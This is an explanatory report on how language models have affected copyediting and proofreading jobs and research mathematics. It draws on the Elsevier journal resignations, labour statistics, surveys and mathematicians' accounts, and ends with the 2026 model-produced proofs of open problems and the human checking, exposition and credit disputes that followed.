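Elsevier replied in early January 2025 with a statement quoted in Retraction Watch's *Elsevier denies AI use in response to evolution journal board resignations*. "We do not use AI in our production processes," the company said. It blamed the errors on a production workflow that the journal had tried out, and said it had returned to the old one in 2024 after the editors complained. It added that most of the departing editors were near the end of their terms. The published parts of the statement don't mention the copyeditor.

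Taylor answered on Science Friday later that month. She said that in an online meeting with Elsevier in the autumn of 2023, she and her fellow editor-in-chief at the time learned that the problems had something to do with AI software the company was trying to train. She conceded that they might have been misinformed, or that Elsevier might have used AI and then stopped.

Another former editor-in-chief, Clément Zanolli, supported her account in a *Science* report, which NeuroDojo's *Elsevier turns generative AI loose on manuscripts for no discernable reason* (2024) quotes in a later update. Elsevier gave *Science* the same explanation about a trial workflow, but without its earlier denial that it used AI. The omission may suggest that Elsevier did use AI, though companies shorten statements for many reasons.

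Both sides agree that a change Elsevier made to production caused the errors, and that the company reversed it in 2024. They disagree about whether the new workflow used AI, and they also seem to disagree about what happened after the reversal. The editors claimed in their resignation statement that AI was still reformatting manuscripts and changing their meaning, while Elsevier said it had gone back to the old process. But on the radio, Taylor described a six-month problem that had ended.

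The errors don't show whether the software was generative AI, the kind that writes text. An ordinary script that puts text into lower case would strip the capital from "Kenya", and a careless file conversion can lose italics. A chatbot would be less likely to lower-case "Kenya", because country names are capitalised in nearly all the text it learned from. NeuroDojo assumed that the software was generative AI, but the editors wrote only "AI" in their statement. Software in training could equally have been a program for labelling the parts of a manuscript. People at Elsevier may also have used the term "AI" loosely in a meeting.

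Hawks wrote that Elsevier's denial, if accurate, changed his view of the story. After *Science* reported the editors' recollections, he held Elsevier responsible for any misunderstanding. He also criticised the editors for not warning authors during the year they believed AI was altering articles. He had published several papers in the journal in that time and didn't remember any such warning. Meanwhile, the journal required authors to declare their own use of AI in writing.

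Taylor thought it mattered more that nobody had checked the pages before they reached the authors. That check is a proofreader's job, and a proofreader would have noticed a page without capitals at a glance, whatever had removed them. The case is good evidence of what happens when a publisher automates a step and leaves the checking to authors and unpaid or part-time editors, but it is weak evidence that a language model replaced a copyeditor. Showing that would require evidence that the publisher paid for copyediting until it introduced the model, and that the model then did the work.

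An employer's explanation is weak evidence for or against AI's role in job losses. A publisher that relies on academics' goodwill has a reason to deny using AI, and a company that is cutting staff may attribute the cuts to new technology rather than admit that sales are falling.

Elsevier named three new editors-in-chief within two weeks of the resignations, and the journal is still publishing.

### The long decline in proofreading jobs

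There is much less evidence about copyeditors as a group than about translators. It consists of a few surveys, the platform figures described earlier, and national headcounts, which have no comparison group.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has a separate category for proofreaders, "proofreaders and copy markers". It counts copyeditors as editors, a much larger category that also includes the executives who run newspapers and magazines. The table gives the number of employees in each category, excluding the self-employed.

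| Year | Proofreaders and copy markers | Editors |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 27,800 | |
| 2005 | 18,070 | |
| 2011 | 11,270 | |
| 2018 | | 95,750 |
| 2023 | 5,490 | |
| 2025 | 4,580 | 91,690 |

The earliest figures come from two Bureau of Labor Statistics publications, *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* (2001) and *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005*. The 2025 figures are also the Bureau's, republished in WageDex's *Proofreaders and Copy Markers Salary* (2026) and *Editor Job Outlook* (2026).

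The United States lost four-fifths of its proofreading jobs between 2000 and May 2023, only six months after ChatGPT's release. Those made up about 96 per cent of the 23,220 jobs lost by 2025. Spelling and grammar checkers, the decline of print and the end of separate typesetting probably account for some of the loss, but the headcounts can't show how much.

The decline has been slightly faster since 2023. Between 2011 and 2023 the number of proofreaders fell by about 5.8 per cent a year. At that rate there would have been about 4,870 in 2025, but the actual figure was 290 lower. The 2023 estimate has a standard error of about 250 jobs, and if the 2025 one is similarly uncertain, a gap of 290 could easily be due to chance. Language models may have sped up the decline, but this count is too small and imprecise to tell.

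Proofreaders' pay has held up better than their employment, rising from an average of $11.89 an hour in 2000 to $24.57 in 2023, while consumer prices rose by about three-quarters. The accounting clerks in the opening section also became fewer and better paid. But the average would rise without anyone getting a raise if publishers, which pay less, cut the most jobs. In 2023 proofreaders earned $19.88 an hour at publishers of newspapers, magazines and books, and $33.75 in advertising and public relations.

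### Editors

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 95,750 salaried editors in 2018, and the number had fallen by about 4 per cent by 2025. If the 2025 figure is as precise as the earlier one, the drop is about 1.9 times its standard error, just short of statistical significance. Even a definite fall would reveal little about copyeditors, because a newspaper could replace all its copyeditors with the same number of commissioning editors without changing the total.

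Editors, including the self-employed, held about 105,000 jobs in 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 103,800 in 2035, a fall of 1 per cent. It attributes the fall to print newspapers and magazines losing readers to other media, though it thinks that people who read for pleasure may keep book editors in work. Newspaper publishers employ 12 per cent of editors, or about 12,600.

The previous projection, for 2024 to 2034, was a rise of 0.6 per cent, according to workxyz's *Editors*, a page that republishes official figures. Both projections amount to almost no change. The latest projection is a loss of 1,100 jobs in ten years, which looks optimistic because salaried editors alone appear to have lost about 4,060 in seven.

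The Bureau of Labor Statistics does mention AI in the national summary of its projections, where it expects generative AI to limit demand for some jobs in the arts and media group, which includes editors. Proofreaders belong to office and administrative support, where the Bureau expects employment to fall by 4.0 per cent, partly because of automation. Office support is a very large group, however, and the number of proofreaders has been falling by more than that every year.

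### What editors report

Of these sources, only surveys record whether people say they have lost work to AI. The largest recent one, Bernoff's *A.I. and the Writing Profession* (2025), covered 1,190 writing professionals from the United States and elsewhere, excluding novelists. Copyeditors were the least likely of 11 occupations to use AI, with 33 per cent using it at least sometimes, compared with 61 per cent of everyone surveyed. The sample included at least 50 of them but probably not many more, so the true figure for copyeditors could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 45 per cent.

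Copyeditors' low use of AI doesn't protect their jobs, because a client can run a text through ChatGPT without telling them. It suggests that few of them were gaining much from the tools in 2025. One who had tried AI a few times called it "unreliable, incomplete, and facile". Another objected on grounds of taste that it replaced the author's voice with corporate language, a problem similar to the over-editing measured in the previous section.

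The figures on lost work cover all the writing professionals. Among the 806 who were freelancers or worked in agencies of ten people or fewer, 40 per cent said AI had reduced their income and 7 per cent said it had increased it. Among those in larger organisations, 10 per cent, or at most 38 people, said their employer had laid off writing staff because it expected AI to make the rest more productive. Some of them may have had the same employer. The difference between the two groups fits the earlier argument that freelancers lose work before staff do, but falls in income are also much more common than layoffs in ordinary times.

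Bernoff also reports that 43 per cent of the sample knew someone who had lost a job to AI. This is a poor guide to how many jobs were lost, because many respondents could know the same person. A quarter of the sample had considered leaving writing or editing because of AI, slightly less than the share among Quebec translators.

Gotham Ghostwriters, an agency that finds human writers for clients, commissioned the survey, and writers' organisations and newsletters distributed it. It probably has the same biases as the translators' surveys, since respondents chose whether to answer and their average age was 51.

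An earlier survey by Intelligent Editing, which makes software for copyeditors, reached about 500 language professionals, apparently in early 2024. AI Sidequest reports that 19 per cent had seen layoffs or slower hiring because of AI, and 20 per cent answered "maybe". The definite answers may also be unreliable, because a freelance copyeditor who stops hearing from a publisher seldom learns whether it bought software, found someone cheaper or printed fewer books.

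Many of the respondents wanted nothing to do with AI. Those willing to use it wanted help most with finding inconsistencies and formatting text and citations. These tasks are tedious and have fairly clear rules, but formatting was what went wrong in Elsevier's trial.

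## A mathematician's record of what models do for him

Mathematicians on university salaries have no lost clients or falling rates to count, so most of the evidence about their daily work comes from their own accounts. Aaron Pixton's is especially useful because he made the same assessment twice. Pixton, who works at the University of Michigan, is an algebraic geometer, meaning he studies shapes defined by polynomial equations. In August 2025, his *Large Language Models in Math* (Pixton, 2025) listed three kinds of work for which he found models helpful and three for which he didn't. He wrote a second paper with the same title a year later (Pixton, 2026).

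By then he used models fairly often, but he thought they sped up his research by no more than about 15 per cent. The main limit was his own understanding of the mathematics, which depended on how long he had spent thinking about it or discussing it with colleagues. He expected other people's experience to differ, because mathematicians work in different ways on different kinds of problems.

| Activity | August 2025 | August 2026 |
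|---|---|---|
| Writing code to calculate examples | Helpful | Helpful |
| Searching the literature | Helpful | Helpful as a starting point |
| Diagrams and typesetting | Helpful | Helpful, including for whole sets of slides |
| Checking | Unhelpful for finding mathematical errors in papers | Good for checking his own ideas |
| Finding proofs | Unhelpful | Rarely useful, apart from an occasional observation |
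| Explaining or summarising papers | Unhelpful | Poor |

### Code, references and typesetting

Pixton likes to work through concrete examples, but the calculations are often too messy to do by hand. In 2025 he described the Python program he wanted, let the model write it, and tested it on smaller cases he had already worked out on paper. This saved him half an hour of writing a program he would never use again, which he sometimes wasn't in the mood to do. By 2026 he could tell a coding agent (a model that writes and runs programs itself) what to compute, and he checked its results no more than he would have checked his own.

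He found literature search with models most useful when he didn't know the name of what he was looking for. In 2025 his work suggested that every connected network should have a natural family of polynomials, with as many members as there are ways to join all the network's points without making a loop. A triangle has three, because any one of its sides can be removed. This is hard to describe in a keyword search, but a model suggested a few papers, and at least one contained exactly what he wanted. He still reads the papers and follows their citations himself.

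Models also draw his diagrams in LaTeX, the typesetting system mathematicians use. In 2025 he often had to fix details such as a label printed on top of a line. By 2026 he could write a paragraph for each slide of a talk, add instructions in brackets, and have an agent format all the slides at once. He doesn't describe a model writing the prose of a paper in either assessment.

### Finding proofs

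Pixton had two objections to models' proofs in 2025. The first was that they were hard to check. A person's proof usually has a few weak points where a reader can see that there might be an error, but a model's proof could go wrong on any line. In one he saw, the model dealt separately with odd and even values of a number *n*. In the even case it wrote that *n*/2 was odd, which is false when *n* is 4, 8 or 12. A false assumption like this can make a hard problem look easy. His other objection was that models used only standard techniques, so even a correct proof wasn't very interesting.

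In 2026 he acknowledged that models had solved important open problems with little human help, but he thought their success rate on problems that look hard was still low. Many of his own questions are open-ended, such as finding a good formula for a quantity, and models seemed to have more trouble with these than with proving or disproving a definite statement.

In one example he gives, he asked a model to prove something by a method he suggested, and it produced a four-step argument. The first step contained a small observation he had missed. Each of the other three relied on a believable intermediate claim with a sketchy or wrong justification. He spent a few days trying to understand these claims and get the model to fix them, then gave up and found a better argument himself. He concluded that he should have taken the observation and ignored the rest.

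### Checking his own ideas

The biggest change was in how Pixton checks statements he half believes or thinks he once knew how to prove. He now asks a model about them. One was that any convex polytope, a flat-sided solid such as a cube, can be cut into simple pieces without adding new corners.

Before asking a model a question, the mathematician has to write a self-contained description that includes all the special conventions he has been using. A serious answer can take up to three hours, so he tends to ask when he is about to take a break. Often he no longer needs the answer, because writing out the question has already cleared up his confusion.

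If the model's reply contains a counterexample, he can usually check it quickly. The number 9, for example, disproves the claim that every odd number above 1 is prime. But if the reply is a long proof that the statement is true, he has to check the proof, which may not be worth the time. This fits the principle he set out in 2025, that models are most useful where their output is easy to verify.

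Models were much worse at explaining other people's papers. Their explanations were either full of unimportant details or so condensed that they became wrong or meaningless. He called reading their summaries "one of the most dangerous things you can do", because a summary may leave out a condition that the theorem needs. Models did sometimes clear up a confusion after he had read a paper himself.

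### Why the gain is only 15 per cent

Code, references and typesetting never took up much of Pixton's time, so doing them faster makes little difference overall. If models save a share *s* of a mathematician's working time, she works faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − *s*).

Suppose she spends 40 hours a week on research, four of them on these technical tasks (both figures are invented). If models did all of that work instantly, *s* would be 0.1 and she would work 11 per cent faster. To work 15 per cent faster, she would have to save just over five hours a week.

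Other mathematicians report larger gains. In October 2026 the pseudonymous blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, estimated a gain of around 50 per cent, which would save a third of the working week. Models often did in minutes what would have taken hours, but were still bad at other parts of the work. dynomight compares this to flying from London to Rome in a plane ten times as fast, but still having to get to the airport and wait to board.

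Both mathematicians describe the same limit, since dynomight also thinks doing mathematics has to include understanding it. The gap between 15 and 50 per cent could easily come from differences in the share of time each spends on work that models do well. Neither reports timing anything.

### Tasks handed over

Mathematicians have most readily handed over the technical work that Pixton describes. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians at their international congress in Philadelphia in July 2026. Their most common use of models was to learn about techniques in unfamiliar areas. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, used to face a 500-page textbook without knowing whether it would help, but a model now points him to the parts he needs.

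Duminil-Copin (2026), a leading researcher, says in *Care for a little more AI?* that models have encyclopaedic knowledge of his field, while he sometimes struggles to remember his own proofs. Models can also speed up experiments. Geordie Williamson told Quanta Magazine, in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), that he could do in 20 minutes an experiment that two years earlier would have taken two weeks. Most of these experiments fail, so much of the gain is that he can try more of them.

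In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (September 2026), the mathematician Matt Baker also reports giving models administrative work, and he adds software, teaching notes and summaries of recent developments. He seems less worried about summaries than Pixton is, perhaps because a missing condition matters less to someone following the news than to someone about to use the theorem.

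Nobody in these accounts mentions a paid assistant who lost work to a model. The closest case involves students. One mathematician told Hall, a reporter for Scientific American, that the work models can feasibly automate is the kind she would normally give to graduate students. If she stops giving it to them, they lose practice, much as new translators did when clients began giving simple texts to machines.

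### Tasks shared

Mathematicians more often share the work of finding and checking proofs with language models. Neckrasov, who used AI more aggressively than anyone else Understanding AI interviewed, pays $200 a month for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. He uses it to search the literature, fill gaps in his proofs and review drafts of his papers. Before he asks it to prove anything, he has a picture of the project and the methods he wants to use, and he then tells it which papers to read and which approach to follow.

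Ernest Ryu of the University of California, Los Angeles, used ChatGPT to work on an open problem in optimisation in October 2025. The model kept producing wrong proofs, but the steps before each error were sometimes correct and useful. He checked them and put the good parts into the next prompt. After about 12 hours over three days he had proved a simplified version, and he proved the full result a few days later.

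In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) says that when a model produces a promising argument, he asks two or three other models what is wrong with it, then reads it critically himself. Their objections save him time, but he doesn't treat their agreement as confirmation, because different models can make the same mistake. He worries most about plausible passages that slip in an extra condition or use a theorem where it doesn't apply, the kind of error Pixton found in 2025.

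A proof assistant such as Lean removes much of this checking, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Baker has used AI to prove new theorems, to formalise them, and to proofread exams and drafts of papers.

### Tasks kept

Mathematicians keep some tasks because models do them badly. Baker lists finding good definitions, creating theories and connecting different subjects, and says he has dozens of problems in his notebooks that the models available to the public can't solve. Idrissi had seen little evidence that models could build a theory over time or decide which results should organise a paper. He also found their exposition poor, with several paragraphs on elementary details and the main point hidden in a passing phrase. (The choice of problems, where taste matters most, belongs to the next section.)

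Mathematicians keep other tasks because they want to do them. Baker and Idrissi both think research is largely meant for people to understand mathematics, and a model can help someone understand a proof but can't understand it for them. Better models could take over developing definitions and theories, but this reason for doing mathematics would remain.

A few mathematicians don't hand any of their work to AI. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* describes a two-person collaboration on highly symmetric networks in which one researcher, Saul Freedman, didn't want AI used at any stage. The pair answered a question that dozens of papers had addressed.

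Joel David Hamkins of the University of Notre Dame told Quanta Magazine that he could no longer set much homework, because students hand in answers from AI. He now relies on quizzes and work in class.

### Counting what papers disclose

The largest data set comes from statements about AI use in mathematics papers. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, collected all 32,944 mathematics papers posted between 1 March and 20 August 2026 to arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before publication. They used the language model GPT-5.6 Terra to search each paper for such statements. It found them in 3,575 papers, 1,712 of which reported help with the mathematics itself, such as proofs.

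The share of papers disclosing any use rose from 4.7 per cent in March to 24.1 per cent in August, and the share disclosing mathematical help rose from 1.4 to 14.1 per cent. The table lists the uses that the disclosing papers mentioned, and a paper can mention several.

| Use | March (250 papers) | 1–20 August (1,083 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Language and formatting | 66% | 59% |
| Code and computation | 39% | 31% |
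| Constructing proofs | 20% | 41% |
| Literature and references | 13% | 18% |
| Formalising and verifying proofs | 9% | 15% |
| Formulating problems | 3% | 4% |

Proofs doubled their share in five months, while formulating problems stayed rare. The figures for literature search are surely too low. Literature search was the most common use among the mathematicians Understanding AI met, yet only 1.6 per cent of all the papers mention it, probably because few people think it needs disclosing. *The Disclosure Tax* (2026), an essay on the website of Washington University in St. Louis, gives another reason for low counts. It describes the writer's colleagues who use AI every day but hesitate to say so in a paper, partly because others might judge them.

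Mathematical help was also far more common in some fields than others, appearing in 11.7 per cent of papers in combinatorics, 6.5 per cent in algebraic geometry (Pixton's field) and 2.2 per cent in partial differential equations. This supports his warning that other people's experience will differ, although some fields may also disclose such help more often than others.

*On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) found much more use in a hand count of all 152 new papers in classical analysis and representation theory from one week in mid-September. Of these, 53 (35 per cent) reported using AI for the mathematics, eight reported using it only for tasks such as language or figures, and six reported not using it. The other 85 had no statement. The share that used AI for the mathematics was therefore at least 35 per cent, and could have been as high as 91 per cent if all 85 had used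 it too.

In the same two fields, Jin and colleagues had found mathematical help in only 6.6 per cent of papers between March and August. Use was growing quickly, and De Bie also included papers listed mainly under other fields, but Jin and colleagues' automatic count may have missed some statements. It has at least one obvious error, giving the average paper as 1.93 pages long with about 106,000 characters. They were still checking samples by hand.

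A disclosure also doesn't reveal how much time a model saved. Pixton could have honestly thanked a model for help with his four-step proof even if using it had set him back several days.

### The missing time study

Nobody seems to have run a controlled study of how much time models save in research mathematics. The nearest is a small experiment on formalising proofs, reported in *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026). Between May and August 2025, seven people, mostly postgraduate or postdoctoral researchers, translated six problems with ordinary written proofs into Lean. Each did three problems in a week with any AI tools they liked and three in a week without. The researchers randomised the order of the weeks.

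Access to AI raised the chance of a correct result by 30 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 10 to 50. It had no clear effect on time. People took an estimated 7 minutes longer with AI, but the true effect could have been from 44 minutes faster to 57 minutes slower.

The participants recorded more than 80 hours of work on 41 attempts, or about two hours per attempt. A 15 per cent gain in speed would save around 16 minutes on a two-hour task, so the study was far too small to detect the gain Pixton estimates. The study also began with a finished proof and took place before coding agents became popular.

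In late 2025, Collins and colleagues also surveyed 31 people with some experience of formal proof, and 27 gave usable answers about how they wanted to work with AI. About two-thirds wanted to keep high-level control, while four never wanted to use AI. The respondents came mostly through mailing lists and social media, and the survey did not record time savings.

In October 2026, Hagen invited mathematicians to write freely about AI and about their own jobs and circumstances (*Informal questionnaire for researchers*, 2026). He says it isn't a rigorous survey. The Mastodon account theHigherGeometer (2026) describes an anonymous poll the following month for people who had published in a mathematics journal in the last five years. Participants rate statements about AI from strongly disagree to strongly agree, so the poll can measure opinions but not hours of work.

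### Early adopters and old models

Personal estimates can err in either direction. Pixton had seen mathematicians share impressive model-written proofs that turned out to be wrong, and suspected that most people overestimate their ability to check them. Someone who misses an error will count the proof as time saved. Time spent using AI doesn't show how much it helps, either. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told Quanta Magazine that he uses it for about two-thirds of his working time, which could mean that it helps him enormously or that it needs a lot of attention.

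Failures also tend to go unreported, but Gómez-Serrano and three colleagues published results for all 67 problems on which they tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system. It improved slightly on the best known answer for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. *AI co-mathematician* (2026), Google DeepMind's paper on another of its systems, concentrates on users' successes, though it acknowledges that others found the tool less effective.

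People who write about using language models are also likely to be enthusiasts with good access to them. Ryu took a job at OpenAI a few months after sharing his proof, and Neckrasov's subscription costs $2,400 a year. But Alice Barbora Tumpach, who wrote Proofs and Prompts' *What AI can do for math* (2026), supports herself through a scholarship programme and has no professional AI account. She used a basic model to correct her English, and wants every mathematics paper to state what resources its authors had.

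The accounts also go out of date quickly. Ragavan, a doctoral student Hall interviewed, said his way of doing research had nothing to do with how he had worked two months earlier. Pixton wrote his second assessment before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, dates the proof to 20 November. Baker wrote his essay soon after OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. He says the solution took millions of dollars' worth of computing on models nobody outside the company could use.

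A breakthrough of that kind doesn't immediately change what a mathematician can do with an ordinary subscription. But Pixton's low opinion of models as problem solvers will probably become outdated before the rest of his record. His figure of 15 per cent may stay accurate for longer, because it depends mostly on how many hours he needs to understand something.

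## Open problems solved by models in 2026, and the work that remained

Pixton measured what models did for one person's research. During the same months, AI companies tried their models on famous open problems, sometimes with enormous amounts of computing, and the models solved many of them.

### From one conjecture in May to hundreds of results in October

According to Fortune, models first solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in mid-2025, but the answers to those problems were already known. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model settled an open question that Paul Erdős had asked 80 years earlier, about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a square grid with unit spacing, for example, have 12 such pairs. Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs could grow only slightly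 faster than the number of points, but the model found arrangements with more pairs than that. OpenAI had not trained the model specially for mathematics and was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems.

On 1 August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, on problems from group theory to cryptography. In September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes an effort that began on 1 September, used roughly 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars.

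The next release was broader and much cheaper. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 major open problems and published results on 372 of them on 6 October. OpenAI described 63 per cent of these (about 234 problems, or 6 per cent of those the model tried) as fully solved, and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. Within four days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

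The estimated computing cost of each result is very roughly $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total was between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each full solution.

### Local smoothing

OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture, published on 26 October, shows how people and models divided the work. The conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge posed in 1991, concerns how sharply waves can focus and for how long.

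Suppose a ring-shaped wave, one metre in radius and one centimetre wide, closes in on its centre. When it arrives, it fills a spot about two centimetres across, with an area 200 times smaller than the ring's. A wave's energy is proportional to its area times the square of its height, so if no energy escapes, the height must grow by a factor of √200, or about 14. But the peak lasts only as long as the wave takes to cross the spot, roughly a fiftieth of the time it spent travelling inwards. Sogge conjectured that extreme focusing is always brief, whatever the wave's starting shape.

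To make this exact, mathematicians measure focusing with a number *p*, where a larger *p* gives more weight to tall peaks. They then ask how smooth the starting wave must be to keep that measurement under control, and they count smoothness in derivatives, including fractions of one. In *n* dimensions of space, controlling the worst single moment costs

(*n* − 1) × (1/2 − 1/*p*) derivatives.

Sogge conjectured that averaging over an interval of time reduces the loss of derivatives by almost 1/*p* when *p* is at least 2*n*/(*n* − 1). In two dimensions with *p* = 4, the loss at the worst moment is a quarter of a derivative, and averaging removes almost all of it.

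The local smoothing conjecture also implies the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns sets that contain a needle of length 1 pointing in every direction. In a plane, such a set can have zero area. The Kakeya conjecture states that even so, its dimension must equal that of the space around it. A narrow beam of waves travels along a thin tube, much like a needle. If tubes in many directions could overlap in very little space, the waves inside them would stay concentrated there for longer than local smoothing allows. Stein's restriction conjecture, another central problem in the same field, also follows from local smoothing.

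Guth, Wang and Zhang proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019, and Wang and Zahl proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. OpenAI's models then proved local smoothing in every dimension, and the other two conjectures with it. The key step was a new auxiliary differential equation, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* ("OpenAI announces three major scientific breakthroughs"; 杨, 2026). In 2025 Pixton complained that models used only standard techniques, a description that fits this proof badly.

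OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a version in Lean the next day. A day is far too short to translate such a proof by hand, so models must have done most of the formalising as well. The company then asked outside experts how to release the result, and on their advice published the model's own text alongside the Lean version. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI's announcement of 26 October, calls such manuscripts "a form of raw research data". It was the experts' job to turn them into something mathematicians understand.

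### Other results from October and November

*OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) also reports that the same announcement included a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A basic problem in computing is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, and the hypothesis states that the time this takes must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Hundreds of papers had assumed the hypothesis to argue that other problems were hard too, so researchers now have to find out which of those conclusions still hold. Two of the three experts OpenAI asked to lead the work, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, had proposed the hypothesis with Francis Zane.

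OpenAI's models also proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of another Millennium Prize problem. The other half, a proof that the theory has a "mass gap", was still open in late November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) describe how they checked the result as a committee of five.

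Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with AI in November. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its library of formal mathematics, have full confidence in the proof after computer checks, according to News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026).

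On 23 November Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, both with Lean versions, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described on his blog. The determinant of a square table of numbers is a sum of products of its entries, and computers can find it quickly. The permanent is the same sum with every minus sign changed to a plus, and the models proved that the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

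| Problem | Posed | Settled by models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős's unit distance conjecture | 1946 | May (false) |
| Navier–Stokes, as the prize problem is written | 2000 | September |
| Local smoothing | 1991 | October |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Around 2000 | October (false) |
| Existence of pure Yang–Mills theory | 2000 | October |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | November |
| VP ≠ VNP | Late 1970s | November |

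People posed every problem in the table, the newest of them about a quarter of a century ago.

### Checking that the theorem is the right one

Lean can accept a proof of the wrong statement. Suppose someone tries to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but accidentally defines "prime" to mean any odd number. Every even number is 1 plus an odd number, so a model could prove the statement in one line, and Lean would accept the proof.

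In early November the Yang–Mills committee, Douglas and colleagues, was comparing the Lean definitions and statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. It found that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. Its members concluded that the hard question was whether the theorem proved was the one announced, since a computer can check the rest.

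The new solution to the Navier–Stokes problem depends on an outside force acting on the fluid, which the Clay Institute's wording allows. The version many experts care about has no such force, and Hall writes that it is unclear whether anyone can extend the method to it. The problem as written is solved, but judging how much that matters takes someone who knows why people asked it.

Nobody can give every result this much attention. Leech and colleagues found that 42 per cent of the results of 6 October, about 156, came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Cole (2026), in *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update*, reports that HumanLean, which flags mismatches in AI proofs, found no errors in a test on nine papers. The sample is small, but if such results hold up, software could do some of this checking.

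Models have very quickly taken over the rest of formalising, which used to be slow and highly skilled work. *Transformation*, a weekly column in Quanta Magazine, reports that Meta claimed in May to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks, but the results were full of errors. In early September, a swarm of Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code, and experts were satisfied with the result. By 9 November, the same job took 30 hours.

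Formalising proofs also uncovers old mistakes. The company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages that no single person had fully understood. It reported 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. Harald Helfgott had been defending a proof about sums of three primes since 2013, and his argument had grown to more than 500 pages. By 10 November the result had a formal proof. Referees and readers had spent years checking such proofs.

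### Explaining the proofs

A formal proof can establish that a result is true without helping a reader understand why. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes reading one of OpenAI's August papers as a specialist. The model had written at length about routine setup, then introduced what he considered the crux in the fourth section without comment. He wrote that the Lean proof gave him no understanding.

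People have had to do much of the explaining afterwards. A group of mathematicians checked the Erdős disproof and wrote a companion paper on the argument and its background. Quanta Magazine reports that after Alpöge published another proof with a confusing write-up, Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois in Chicago wrote a note streamlining it. Alpöge admitted that he had been too excited to take the time to explain the result clearly. In October, according to the newsletter *No. 031* (Torres, 2026), the Fields medallist Terence Tao announced a public repository where mathematicians can correct and rewrite OpenAI's papers.

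Some of this work exists only because of haste. Yuen wished OpenAI had spent a couple more prompts on its write-up, and in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* OpenAI promised better exposition in future releases. Models may well learn to write clearer papers, but a mathematician still has to read them to learn anything. OpenAI's repository held 719 manuscripts in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). If one expert needed a hypothetical two weeks to understand and rewrite each manuscript, the job would take about 30 working years.

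### Credit

Models are also poor at acknowledging where their ideas come from. Douglas and colleagues found that the Yang–Mills proof did not properly credit the earlier work it rests on. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* describes a passage near the start of an OpenAI paper that closely resembles one in a paper posted a decade earlier, which OpenAI had not cited. The writer thinks the model must have seen the earlier paper in training. Two people using the same standard method can write similar passages independently, but the writer notes that the literature on the topic is small enough to check. A human author who missed the earlier paper would expect a referee to mention it.

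The committee delayed publication of the Yang–Mills material while it checked correctness and attribution, and physicists argued about whether the delay was justified. The committee's members still think a short delay is useful, because a result can then appear with an account of what it establishes. They also decided that the group doing the checking shouldn't set the rule on delays. On 25 November they released everything they had and marked the unchecked items.

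The dispute over Navier–Stokes was angrier. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had been working on closely related questions about fluids, and had been using OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI had learned of a direction from their work and rushed to pursue it. According to Hall, he asked Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI whether its model had had access to his prompts, and Bubeck said no. Buckmaster alleges that Bubeck wouldn't say whether the company had used customers' data in training. This is one side's account, and it doesn't establish that OpenAI took anything. But a mathematician who discusses an unpublished idea with a company's model now has reason to ask how the company may use it, because the company may be working on the same problem.

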